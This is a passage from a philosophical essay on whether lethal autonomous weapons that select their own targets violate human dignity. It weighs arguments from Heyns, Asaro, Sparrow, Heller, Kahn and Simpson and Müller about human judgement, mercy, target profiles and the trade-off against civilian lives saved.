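In all these examples, humans classified and killed the victims, so the history is poor evidence that selection by a machine is an indignity in itself. It better supports the prediction that armies which kill by category will let the categories grow too broad. That prediction is plausible, but whether it comes true also depends on the army. Renic and Schwarz accept that systems can restrain violence, as the standardised rules of war do, and a profile limited to soldiers in uniform would be narrower than the category some American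 troops used in Vietnam.

### Uniforms, bombs and respectful commanders

The premise about sensor data is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than talk of people becoming "zeros and ones" suggests. A drone pilot also sees his target through digital data, yet he recognises a person on the screen, which the weapon does not do and would not do with more data. A thousand measurements of how a man walks bring a weapon no closer to recognising him as a person than a mine's measurement of his weight does. The people who wrote the target profile, however, know that it describes human beings.

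It is harder to show that killing on this basis treats someone as a thing, because armies have always attacked people by category. The law of war lets a soldier shoot someone for belonging to the enemy's armed forces. A sniper who sees a uniform 600 metres away may know nothing else about the man wearing it. Human Rights Watch objects that an autonomous weapon cannot take account of a person's motivations, background or beliefs, but the sniper doesn't take account of them either.

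Critics can reply that a uniform is part of a public arrangement, in which a soldier knows that it makes him a target and knows how to surrender. A target profile is usually secret, so a person cannot tell which of his movements or features might match it. This objection is good against a profile based on gait or apparent age, but much weaker against one based on the enemy's uniform. Neil Renic seems to accept a similar distinction. According to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life*, he said at a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that a uniformed enemy on the deck of a ship, away from civilians, would be a less problematic target. He was much more worried that someone would program a weapon to look for "military-age males".

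Another reply is that the sniper can still be moved by seeing that his target is a person. Saxon cites a Confederate officer's account of the battle of Fredericksburg in 1862, in which the Confederates did not counter-attack the beaten Union army because they did not want more bloodshed. A soldier who is allowed to attack anyone in a category can therefore still respond to its members as people. Whether the target has a right to that response is a further question, which does not depend on how the attacker classifies people.

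Bombs are another problem for the argument, because a bomb registers nothing about the people it kills, and it is hard to see why being sensed and matched to a profile should be more degrading than being blown up without being sensed. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a combatant is killed by an autonomous weapon or by a human combatant. The critics' best answer is probably that a bomb plays no part in choosing the victim, because that choice is made by the crew, who can recognise people. By that standard, critics should also object to anti-personnel mines and to shelling a crossroads in the hope of hitting passing soldiers.

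Defenders can also argue that only people treat others with respect or contempt. Suppose a commander lets his weapon operate for only a few minutes and only against soldiers in the open, and refuses to use it until engineers have shown that it recognises surrender. He takes these precautions because he thinks of the enemy as human beings. The weapon can no more respect them than a rifle can. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller similarly writes that these weapons "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them". Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because it ignores how the systems behave in real wars. Schwarz and Renic (2025) continue the dispute in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, their reply in a symposium on Heller's work.

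Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the strongest version of the argument from respect works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which a commander kills, Sparrow thinks that what respect requires is largely a matter of convention. Breaking a convention can still be a serious wrong. Burial customs are conventions, and throwing a body into a latrine is an outrage. If most people regard death by robot as contemptuous, a commander who knows this and uses a robot to kill anyway shows some contempt, whatever he feels. But conventions can change, and people might come to see such weapons as they now see guided missiles.

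Good intentions are not a complete defence, however. A slave owner may be fond of his slaves and feed them well, but he still treats them as property, because he can sell them. Critics could say that killing by profile also leaves no room for the target to count as a person, however decent the commander is. This seems right if the weapon would kill a man who had surrendered. If it would attack only people whom a conscientious soldier would also shoot, it is less clear what the practice leaves out, apart from the human decision itself.

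### Doubts about relying on dignity

Pop complains that critics rarely explain what they mean by dignity. If dignity rests on people's ability to make their own choices, then killing someone with an autonomous weapon destroys that ability, but so does killing him with a rifle. If dignity is a high rank, it might be an insult to be killed by something of lower rank. Pop thinks this would imply, absurdly, that bacteria and wild animals violate the dignity of the people they kill. She recommends leaving the concept out of the debate until the people who use it agree on what it means.

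Her objection to the idea of rank has an answer. A duke who dies of a fever has not been insulted, because nobody sent the bacteria, but he might well feel insulted if the king sent a dog to kill him. On this view, the disrespect lies in one person's choice to have a machine kill another, which brings back Sparrow's point about convention.

Birnbacher objects to "inflationary" uses of the word "dignity". He thinks dignity belongs to individuals and not to humanity as a whole, and that calling every wrong an offence against dignity makes the word meaningless. He would limit it to a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. On his account, being killed by an autonomous weapon is not demeaning in itself.

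Sharkey is more sympathetic. She concludes that autonomous weapons do offend human dignity, but that other weapons and even some other robots do too. A pacifist may think that all killing in war violates dignity, and someone else may object to every weapon that causes extreme suffering, such as chemical weapons. Only people who think that a machine must not take a life it cannot value will regard autonomous weapons as a special case. Sharkey supports a ban but prefers to base it mainly on machines' inability to tell civilians from fighters. That argument is clearer but, unlike the argument from dignity, it would lose force if the machines improved enough, which she doubts will happen.

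Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, challenges those who want an absolute ban to name a property that all of these weapons and no others have, and that is always incompatible with dignity. He thinks they have not agreed on one, and each of the obvious candidates fails at least one of these conditions.

| Proposed property | Do all autonomous weapons have it? | Do only autonomous weapons have it? | Does it always violate dignity? |
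|---|---|---|---|
| Selects targets without human intervention | Yes | Yes | No. A ship's gun may shoot down a missile with nobody aboard |
| Registers people only as sensor data | No. The Harpy looks for radars | No. Software that merely advises a pilot may do the same | Disputed |
| Kills people whom no human has considered individually | No. Some attack only unmanned objects | No. Gunners may shell a crossroads | Only if much ordinary shelling does too |
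| Cannot recognise surrender | Not necessarily. Future software might | No. An artillery shell cannot either | No. The target may be unmanned |

This is a serious problem for anyone who says that every autonomous weapon violates dignity. But critics can give up that claim and object only to weapons whose profiles describe people. Their objection also doesn't have to rest on a property that only these weapons have. Torture, for example, is wrong because of the suffering and humiliation it causes, even though other things cause these too.

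Kahn thinks dignity sometimes forbids autonomous weapons and sometimes requires them. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while an advanced weapon could tell civilians from fighters much more reliably. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if capturing the position would also prevent atrocities. He draws the same conclusion if a second, better-disciplined company is available but the weapon is still more reliable.

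Kahn reaches this view without denying that such weapons can express contempt. Few people would mind if a university sent a robot to kill diseased vermin in a building it had bought, but many would mind if an army dealt with human beings in the same way. But Kahn distinguishes basic dignity, which torture and enslavement violate, from less urgent kinds, and he gives basic dignity nearly absolute priority. He thinks that failing to protect civilians probably violates basic dignity, while contempt for enemy combatants is a lesser violation.

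Kahn's argument depends mostly on this ranking, which he admits he states "rather dogmatically". Someone who thinks killing a person like vermin is among the worst things one can do to him will not accept it. The German court also refused to let the protection of some people justify treating others as objects, though Kahn could answer that the court was protecting innocent passengers, not combatants. Kahn's examples depend on weapons that did not exist when he wrote. In July 2022, he thought there were few situations, if any, in which one could expect autonomous weapons to be consistently more discriminating than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

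### People and the vehicles they sit in

Most campaigners who appeal to dignity would not ban every weapon that selects its own targets. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) calls for a ban on those that would target people directly, "as opposed to, say, military vehicles". Human Rights Watch and the ICRC also want to prohibit weapons that target people. According to Brehm, a German army paper of October 2019 similarly excluded weapons intended mainly for use against things such as tanks, aircraft and ships.

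States have made this kind of distinction before. They restrict anti-personnel mines more severely than anti-tank mines, and the ban on blinding lasers protects people's eyes but not cameras. However, a weapon in the vehicle-search case may kill the three or four people inside a tank, who are not part of its target profile.

Taken literally, the objectification argument does not apply to the tank's crew, because the weapon has correctly classified a tank as a thing. But if the objection is that something unable to recognise a person has selected a target and killed people, it applies equally to the crew and to a soldier on foot. Critics who exempt tanks therefore need another reason to think the crew's position is different.

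One possible reason is that an army gains from destroying the tank itself. It would attack an empty tank, and would often be satisfied if the crew escaped unhurt. But the army may not care whether the crew escapes, and trained crews are sometimes harder to replace than tanks. A better reason may be that the crew can get out. Once they have left the tank and moved away, they no longer fit the target profile, whereas a man whose own body fits the profile cannot leave it behind. This resembles the German court's point that hijackers could save themselves by turning the plane away. Both depend on having time to act, which a crew does not have if they first learn of the weapon when it hits them.

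The German judges also refused to regard passengers as part of the aircraft that carried them. Tank crews are not innocent captives, so the ruling does not protect them from attack, but it counts against saying that a strike on a tank is simply a strike on an object. Brehm thinks many objections to targeting people also apply to targeting objects, although she allows that such attacks may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

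The line also depends on why the army wants the vehicle destroyed. Suppose insurgents travel in white pickup trucks, and an army sends weapons to find and destroy white pickup trucks in their district. The target profile describes only a vehicle, but the army is using it to find the men inside and would gain nothing by destroying an empty truck. The profile is therefore, in effect, a description of people. If dignity forbids killing people by profile, it should forbid this as well, and a ban based only on what the sensors detect would not cover it.

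## Whether only a human may decide to kill a person

A critic can drop the charge that target profiles turn people into things and still think that no machine may select a person to kill. On this view, killing is so serious that a human must first judge that it is justified.

1. Killing a person is permissible only if someone has judged that this killing is justified.
2. Only a being that grasps the value of a life can make that judgement.
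3. No machine grasps it.
4. When a weapon selects a person by itself, no human has judged that killing him is justified.
5. The people who use such a weapon therefore wrong the person it kills, even if he is a lawful target and the strike is accurate.

A commander with only a general intention has judged a kind of killing rather than "this killing", and much of the dispute among critics is about whether that is enough.

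### Killing without deliberation

Human rights law forbids "arbitrary" killing. Heyns argued in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, published four years after his report to the Human Rights Council, that a killing is arbitrary if no human has deliberated about it. Someone must "take the time and apply his or her mind" and conclude that force is necessary. He compares this with the work of courts, where he thinks people would refuse to let a computer pass sentence even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a judge's.

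Heyns's closest comparison is with the mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it orders judges to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because nobody then considers whether the particular defendant should die. He thinks people who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon do much the same. They decide in advance about imagined cases and cannot know the circumstances in which the weapon will fire.

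The comparison is imperfect because a convicted prisoner is in custody and his judge has time to think, whereas soldiers, as Heyns accepts, may kill enemy soldiers simply for belonging to the other side's forces. It still holds in one respect. The law of war permits a soldier to shoot an enemy but does not require him to, and a weapon that fires at everyone who matches its target profile turns that permission into a rule with no exceptions.

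Heyns's argument has a legal gap. He explains that in combat the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary. An attack that lacks human deliberation but otherwise follows that law is therefore arbitrary only if the law requires such deliberation, and no treaty expressly does.

### Human judgement as part of due process

Asaro (2012) argues in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He connects this duty with due process, the requirement that authorities follow a fair procedure before they take someone's life or liberty. Very little due process is possible in battle, where an enemy soldier gets no hearing or lawyer, but a human can still consider whether there is good enough reason to kill him.

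Asaro thinks the law of war already contains this requirement implicitly. As Heyns summarises the argument, nobody can delegate a power he does not have, and soldiers have no power to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot delegate such a power to a machine. The argument holds only if a commander who authorises a weapon and sets its limits has not applied his mind to the killings that follow, which the commander's defenders would deny.

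Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues instead that the rule of distinction regulates how people use weapons and cannot support a general ban on autonomous weapons that exist now or will exist soon. He points out that Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so the protection does not depend on what the attacker actually believes. Attackers can comply either by recognising that an enemy is incapacitated or by restricting the weapon to attacking people who clearly are not. This suggests that compliance depends on whether the classification is right, not on who makes it. Asaro could answer that the same treaty addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that only people can plan or decide.

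Some critics propose the rule as a new principle instead of looking for it in existing law. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published without endorsing, presents "machines shall not decide to kill" as a principle that earlier generations never needed because no machine could plausibly have made the decision. This avoids the legal difficulty, but the principle then needs its own moral defence.

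### The relation between killer and killed

Robert Sparrow looks for that defence in an essay on war by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever people intentionally do to someone must be aimed at him as a person. A soldier who shoots at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing, but a soldier who shot the gunner's children to make him stop would not be responding to anything about the children. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow suggests that the rule of distinction rests on Nagel's idea. An attacker who asks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked. If a robot decides whom to attack, nobody has acknowledged that the person who dies might have had that right.

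Sparrow concedes that this holds only if the robot, and not the commander, does the killing. The commander does not know whom the robot will find, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates does not know who is there either. When soldiers lay a mine, it is not yet even settled who will step on it. If the users of these weapons can stand in the right relation to their victims, so can the commander. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make people more uncomfortable about missiles and mines.

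Sparrow also argues that the more advocates praise these weapons for making complex decisions without help, the harder it is to believe that the weapons merely transmit a commander's intention. And if the robot is only a means of killing, critics may still ask whether it is a decent one. Defenders often say that a missile does the same harm whether it comes from a piloted aircraft or an autonomous one. Sparrow answers that the commander sends a robot to fire the missile rather than firing it herself, so the robot is part of how she kills, and convention may make killing that way disrespectful.

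### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement does not consist in applying a list of rules, so a programmed machine cannot reproduce it. The second is that even a machine that always reached the same verdict as a good person would not reach it for the right reasons.

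Suppose two snipers each shoot an enemy officer who is directing fire at their comrades. One shoots to stop the shelling. The other enjoys killing, and keeps to the rules only because he would otherwise lose his job. Both shots are lawful and have the same result, but most people would think worse of the second sniper. A machine that fired the same shot would do so neither out of cruelty nor to save anyone.

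It is harder to show that acting without good reasons makes the killing itself wrong. If the officer was a legitimate target for the first sniper, he was presumably one for the second, and it would be strange to say that only the second violated his rights. The fault seems to lie in the second sniper himself. A commander who could choose between them would still have a reason to send the first. The objection may therefore count against sending a machine without showing that the people it kills are wronged.

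A rifle has no reasons for what it does, and nobody objects to rifles because of that. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that an autonomous weapon is not inert like a rifle, because armies build it to do everything a soldier would do in its place. But a weapon can do a soldier's task without having any reasons, good or bad. If it has none, it seems more natural to ask about the commander's reasons for sending it, which may have been good.

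### The chance of mercy

In December 1943 a German fighter pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a damaged Allied B-17 bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to argue that force in war normally has to pass two barriers. It must be lawful, and a human being must think it warranted in that particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second barrier, so they will kill some people whom a soldier would have spared.

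Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. But the hope of doing so has never disappeared entirely, and he thinks a world without it would be bleaker, even for people who never face a weapon that selects its own targets.

Heller gives three answers in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023): compassion is irrelevant to whether soldiers obey the law of war, stress and anger do far more harm than compassion does good, and compassion can itself have bad results. The first does not affect Heyns's argument, which concerns killings that the law allows. The third fits the Stigler case rather well, because the men he spared could have gone back to bombing German cities. We cannot tell from Stigler's story whether compassion does more good than anger does harm, because that depends on the total good and harm.

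Heller also quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who thinks some victims might prefer to be killed by a machine. Someone who begs a soldier for his life and sees that the soldier could take pity but will not may suffer more than someone facing a weapon incapable of pity.

A deeper problem is that the enemy has no right to mercy. If Stigler had fired, the law of war would have allowed it, and few people would say that he had wronged the crew by not being merciful. An autonomous weapon's lack of mercy therefore does not show that it wrongs the people it kills. But it does give armies a reason to keep soldiers in a position to hold their fire, because some killings that the law allows are pointless or cruel.

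Heyns limits his article to force against people, but his best example, Stigler's case, involved an aircraft. The damaged bomber would probably still have fitted a target profile for B-17s, so the example counts just as much against weapons that search for occupied vehicles.

### Soldiers as they are

Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research show that real people fall far short of this, especially in danger. In a firefight, most soldiers want to survive and have no time to reflect on the value of the enemy's life. Heller adds that fighting from a distance doesn't necessarily help. He cites drone operators who compared killing to a video game, and studies that found far less post-traumatic stress among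 drone crews than among troops who fought at close range.

The figures on stress are weak evidence, since a person can understand what he has done without becoming ill. Heller himself cites a study in which drone operators had more psychiatric symptoms than pilots of crewed aircraft. But he is probably right that many killings in war involve little reflection, and it would be odd to reject a machine for not reflecting when soldiers rarely do.

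Critics can reply that people's failure to meet a standard does not refute it. Judges sometimes sentence defendants while tired or bored, but nobody concludes that sentencing doesn't require a judge. Sparrow argues similarly in *Robots and respect* that it is reasonable to expect soldiers to comply perfectly with the requirement to protect civilians, though they rarely do, because they have the power and the freedom to comply. A soldier who shoots without thinking has failed to do something he could have done, and others can blame him for it.

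A quick decision can still involve judgement. A driver who brakes for a child in the road does not deliberate, but she would not have braked for a paper bag. A trained soldier who fires within a second at a figure in a doorway may likewise be responding to what he sees, and he would have held his fire if the figure had been a child.

The drawback of this reply is that it lowers the standard. Critics who insist that someone reflect before each killing must conclude that much infantry fighting is impermissible. But if they accept split-second recognition, they have to explain how it differs from a weapon matching sensor readings to a profile. The best explanation is probably that a soldier can respond to something nobody told him to look for, and can refuse to shoot even when everything matches. A soldier in blind panic can do neither, so on this account his shots lack judgement too.

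Defenders of these weapons accuse critics of idealising human soldiers. Renic and Schwarz make a similar charge against the defenders, whose accounts of the weapons they find too abstract. If the comparison must include frightened and exhausted soldiers, it should also include weapons that are jammed, badly maintained or used outside the conditions in which engineers tested them.

### Whether the person who launches the weapon has judged

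Heller also argues that a human has made the judgement. When an autonomous weapon kills, he writes, the human who decided to kill is whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins similarly doubt that a weapon that was not a full moral agent could break the relation between the target and the person who deploys the weapon.

Like Robillard's similar argument, this does not answer critics who complain that no human has judged this particular person. Heller's reply is that armies have long been content to decide only about kinds of targets, and he gives examples:

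- The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can be dropped by a helicopter that has detected a submarine by sonar. It then pursues any submarine within its range.
- The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine of the Cold War, told Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound and fired a torpedo at any that came close enough.
- In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a place where they suspect the enemy is hiding, so that he moves or shoots back.
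- In "barrage fire", they fill an area with fire instead of aiming at a particular target.

The CAPTOR is the strongest of these examples, because nobody would have considered the particular submarine it attacked, and the submarine's crew would probably have died. In the helicopter example, the crew has found a submarine and judged that they may attack it, although the torpedo might hit another one. Soldiers who shoot at a suspected position have also made a judgement about that position, and they can stop when someone runs out with his hands up.

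A critic can accept the consequence and say that the CAPTOR was wrong. Many people now think the same of anti-personnel mines, which armies once regarded as ordinary equipment, so military acceptance of a weapon is a weak argument for it. But the premise about human judgement becomes less plausible with each further weapon the critic has to condemn. As Wood points out, the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers many that armed forces have had for decades.

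The ICRAC essay would exempt systems that defend people against incoming weapons, provided that humans supervise them continuously. This exemption is consistent with the argument from human judgement, since a missile is not a person. The exemption is riskier when the system might mistake an airliner for an attacker.

The same essay raises a puzzle about missiles that call off their attack when they detect people near the target. Such a missile seems harmless or even desirable, yet it would in effect be deciding whether to kill. It is consistent with the principle if the principle requires only that a human approve every killing. If a crew has approved the strike, any deaths it causes have human approval, and a missile that turns away only spares people the crew was willing to kill.

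### A judgement made hours earlier

Asaro and Heyns disagree about judgements made in advance. Asaro wants a human determination in every case, while Heyns asks for deliberation somewhere in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, though not necessarily before every release of force. Heyns thinks humans may retain meaningful control even if they only program the weapon, as long as they have a real opportunity to override it. He imagines a weapon that enters a building, finds an enemy commander whom a human has identified and kills only him, when the alternative is to flatten the building with civilians inside. He thinks this could be acceptable, partly because the weapon would strike soon after launch and in a confined space.

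One way to test a judgement about a category is to ask whether seeing the individual could have changed it. A naval officer decides that his forces may attack any submarine in a strait where only the enemy has submarines. Learning about each boat as it arrived would seldom change his mind. Another officer decides that a weapon may attack any armed man in a valley between noon and six o'clock. If he could see the men, he might find that one is wounded, another is a boy of fourteen and a third is guarding goats. At noon he judged that armed men in the valley are usually legitimate targets, which does not amount to judging that killing the boy is justified.

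Asaro could object even if the men in the valley were alike in every way that mattered. A court that convicted twenty rioters together, without considering each one separately, would wrong each of them even if all were guilty. But courts must consider defendants individually because punishment depends on what each person did, whereas the law of war lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers because they belong to the enemy's armed forces. If the men really are all alike, it is hard to say what judging each one separately would add, apart from the chance of mercy.

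The versions of the argument therefore give different results in the three cases.

| What the argument asks for | Chosen-vehicle case | Vehicle-search case | Person-search case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns: human deliberation somewhere in the chain | Present | Perhaps present, under tight limits | Rarely present |
| Asaro: a human determination in every case | Present | Absent | Absent |
| *Robots and respect*: a relation between killer and killed | Present | Present if the commander is the killer | Present if the commander is the killer |
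| Purves and colleagues: action for the right reasons | Depends on the pilot | Depends on whether the commander's reasons count | Depends on whether the commander's reasons count |
| A chance of mercy | Until the link fails | None after launch, unless someone can recall the weapon | None after launch, unless someone can recall the weapon |

None of the versions gives much reason to object to the drone that completes its approach after the radio link fails.

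In the vehicle-search case, the result depends on how much the commander would have learned from a closer look. A tank in open country during a battle is more like the submarine in the strait than the boy in the valley, so Heyns may accept a judgement made shortly beforehand, though Asaro would not if there were people inside the tank.

The argument is most convincing in the person-search case, because much of what matters about a person is visible only on the spot. This reason does not apply to the weapon that Heyns imagines entering a building. That weapon also kills a person, but someone has already judged that this man may be attacked, so it is closer to the chosen-vehicle case.

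### A machine that grasped the value of a life

The claim that no machine can make the judgement is partly about present technology. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack many of the capacities people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the point where thought becomes practical. Someone who judges that a killing would be wrong is normally moved not to do it, as well as classifying it as wrong.

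A far more capable machine might do much of this, at least outwardly. It might notice a surrender that no engineer had described to it, explain why a lawful attack would be cruel and decline to carry it out. The objection that moral judgement does not reduce to rules would also have less force than it has against conventional programs, because software that learns from examples need not follow rules that anyone wrote down. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could still say that the machine gave the right answers without caring about the reasons for them.

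Heyns would not accept any such performance as enough, because he thinks machines by their nature can never understand the importance of life. He admits that some humans don't understand it either, which creates a difficulty for his view. If a soldier without empathy may decide to kill, the judgement doesn't require empathy. Otherwise, being human is not sufficient, and armies ought to keep such people away from weapons.

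Heyns also thinks it matters that machines are not mortal. Someone who will die presumably understands better what he is taking from another person. But many religious believers accept that an immortal God may judge who lives and dies, so they do not think that only a mortal can grasp the value of a life. Perhaps the objection is really about equality, and only someone who will also die may decide to kill a person. That would exclude even a machine with perfect moral understanding, but the objection would then be less about the quality of the machine's judgement than about its standing to judge.

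Without such an addition, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that only a moral agent, not necessarily a human, may decide to kill. Sparrow allows that a machine could be a moral agent, though he thinks nobody is close to building one. An army that had such a machine could no longer defend it as a mere tool of its commander. The machine might refuse to fight, and the army would have to ask what right it had to send the machine into battle.

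## Whether saving lives can justify machine selection

Suppose an army is fighting enemy infantry near a town. When soldiers select the targets, every 100 strikes kill 12 civilians. When a weapon selects them, as in the person-search case, every 100 strikes kill 8. In both cases the army carries out the same number of strikes and kills the same number of enemy fighters, say 200. The evidence for such a gain is thin, and an army with better weapons might strike more often, but suppose neither doubt applies. Anyone who objects to the weapon on grounds of dignity then has to say whether the army should let four more civilians die in every 100 strikes.

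### How much dignity counts

If dignity is an absolute bar, the army may not use the weapon, even if soldiers would kill 1,000 civilians and the weapon would kill none. The German court reasoned similarly about hijacked airliners. But the bar does not require the army to carry out the strikes that kill 12 civilians. It can also hold its fire, and people who take dignity this seriously would probably want it to do so more often.

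If only outcomes count, the army should use the weapon even if it would save only one life. Someone who holds this view can still count indignity as a harm, along with fear and grief, but would have to show that these harms are worse than four deaths. They might also oppose the weapon because it would make wars more likely, which is a different objection.

Many people hold something in between, that dignity is a strong reason which enough lives can outweigh. They need some idea of how many lives are enough. Suppose that each person killed on a machine's selection suffers a wrong in addition to his death, and that this wrong is w times as bad as the death of a civilian. If the weapon kills N people and saves S civilians, the gain outweighs the wrong when

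S > w × N.

In the example the weapon kills 208 people and saves 4, so its use is justified only if w is below about 1/52. Someone who thinks the indignity is a tenth as bad as a civilian's death should reject the weapon, because 208 such wrongs would equal about 21 deaths. Someone who thinks the indignity is a hundredth as bad should accept the weapon. Even a modest concern for dignity can therefore outweigh the lives saved, because everyone the weapon kills suffers the indignity and only a few people are saved.

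This calculation assumes that indignities add up, which many people would deny. No number of insults seems as bad as a death. If we instead compare people one at a time, a civilian who loses her life has a much stronger complaint than a fighter whom a machine selects but who would have died anyway, so the weapon looks acceptable. People who agree about how bad the indignity is can therefore still disagree about the weapon if they differ on whether small wrongs to many people can outweigh a large loss to one.

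Whether "enough lives" means a total or a rate also matters. If the weapon must save at least 100 lives in total, the rule forbids the army to use it in a campaign of 100 strikes but allows it in one of 2,500, even though every strike has the same expected effects. A rate, such as lives saved per person killed, avoids this odd result.

### The case for the more careful weapon

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines could behave better than soldiers. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) describes his position as holding that using such machines is justified if fewer lives would be lost than if humans did the fighting, which he thinks is probable. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) lists the reasons people commonly give for expecting this: a machine has no life to protect, can carry many kinds of sensor and process their readings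 quickly, and has none of the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, makes the case from a commander's point of view in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where the Iraqi army placed anti-aircraft weapons next to legally protected sites. He had his aircraft drop bombs with no explosive in them, which were accurate enough to destroy the weapons and spare the sites. Deptula expects autonomous weapons to make more such strikes possible. He adds that software does not get tired, hungry or vengeful, and that an uncrewed aircraft can circle for a long time to confirm a target.

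The inert bombs illustrate precision well, but people had chosen their targets. Deptula also thinks the speed of autonomous weapons would shorten wars and so save lives on both sides. Speed and patience are both advantages, but a weapon cannot have both in the same attack. His weakest argument is that these weapons are not indiscriminate because by definition they can select targets. A weapon could select every moving vehicle as a target and still be indiscriminate.

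In its 2019 paper, the United States went further and suggested that using a reliable autonomous function to hit a chosen target could count as a feasible precaution for reducing civilian casualties. It then applied the idea to weapons that find their own targets. A system that attacked enemy forces as they entered an area might be more discriminating than a marked minefield or artillery fire, and using it "might even be regarded as an additional precaution that should be taken". Since the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, an army that had such a weapon might be obliged to use it.

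The American wording is cautious, and the paper compares the weapon with mines and shells, which don't identify anyone. This makes the suggestion persuasive for an army that would otherwise lay mines. It doesn't show that an army should prefer the weapon to a soldier who looks at each target, though the same reasoning would apply in the invented example, with 8 deaths against 12. Another possible advantage the paper mentions is that engineers can update the software to avoid civilian casualties. A correction could then reach every weapon of that type, whereas an army has to train each new soldier.

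*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, sets an even lower standard. It argues that states must use autonomous weapons once these obey the law of war as well as systems such as piloted drones do on average. On this view, civilians need not be better off, because the benefit goes to soldiers, who would suffer less psychological harm and bear less guilt.

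### The civilians who are spared

The four civilians have dignity too. If dignity is the worth every person has, it is odd to mention it only for the people the weapon kills.

Critics can answer that dignity limits how one may treat people and is not a quantity to maximise. A doctor may not kill one patient to give that patient's organs to five others, although the five also have dignity. On this view, an army that refuses to use the weapon does not treat the four as things, because it kills them by mistake or as a side effect of attacks on somebody else.

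This answer works less well for an army than for a doctor. The doctor who refuses lets five people die of their diseases, and in the airliner case the hijackers threatened the people on the ground, but the army itself kills the 12 civilians. The commander is choosing between two ways of killing people, so refusing the weapon does not keep him from killing. If he knows that one way would spare four civilians and rejects it because of how enemy fighters would die, he owes the four a justification. An absolutist would say that he has one, because using the weapon would wrong the fighters, though this would probably not satisfy the civilians' families.

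### A fair distribution of risk

The philosophers Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons but accept that a benefit to some people does not by itself justify harming others. They illustrate this with an example from another philosopher, James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 can be expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which reduces expected deaths to 11. The second policy can be expected to save nine more lives but seems unfair, because a million people face five times their original risk for the sake of the others.

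An autonomous weapon might look unfair in the same way, because it removes an army's own soldiers from danger and exposes foreign civilians to a new kind of accident. Simpson and Müller reply that these civilians were already in danger from human soldiers. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but if the villagers are less likely to drown than before, they have gained from it, and it does not matter that other people gain more.

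Simpson and Müller conclude that an army may use weapons that select their own targets only if the risk to civilians is lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as technology can feasibly make it. They call the required reliability the tolerance level, and explain it with a bridge. An engineer is to blame if his bridge falls because he used too much sand in the concrete, but perhaps nobody is to blame if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge. Similarly, if a weapon that met both conditions killed one civilian for every 100 combatants, those deaths would infringe the victims' rights but not violate them, because using the weapon would have been permissible.

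The weapon in the example meets the first condition on average, but it might not meet it for everyone. Suppose the area has 100,000 civilians, of whom 10,000 are farm workers who carry long-handled tools. If the soldiers' mistakes are spread evenly, about 1.2 of the 12 civilians they kill are farm workers. The software makes fewer mistakes with most people but tends to mistake these tools for rifles, so 6 of the 8 civilians it kills are farm workers. Total deaths fall by a third, but the farm workers' risk rises fivefold, as it did for the unlucky million in Lenman's example. Simpson and Müller compare the risks to civilians as a group. By their own reasoning, though, the army would have to make each group of civilians safer, or at least keep the weapon away from fields where people are working.

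Simpson and Müller's argument is about civilians. They assume that combatants have no complaint about being killed, which people who appeal to dignity reject. They answer the dignity objection separately, by predicting that the horror of death by robot will fade as robots become familiar. Shoppers got used to self-checkout machines, and hardly anyone now thinks artillery disrespectful. The prediction may well be right, but people have also got used to practices that were wrong, so the fading of a reaction does not show that it was mistaken. Simpson and Müller do not claim to have shown that the weapons are permissible all things considered. They take seriously, for example, the worry that the power these weapons provide would make governments too ready to go to war.

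### Reasons to refuse the gain

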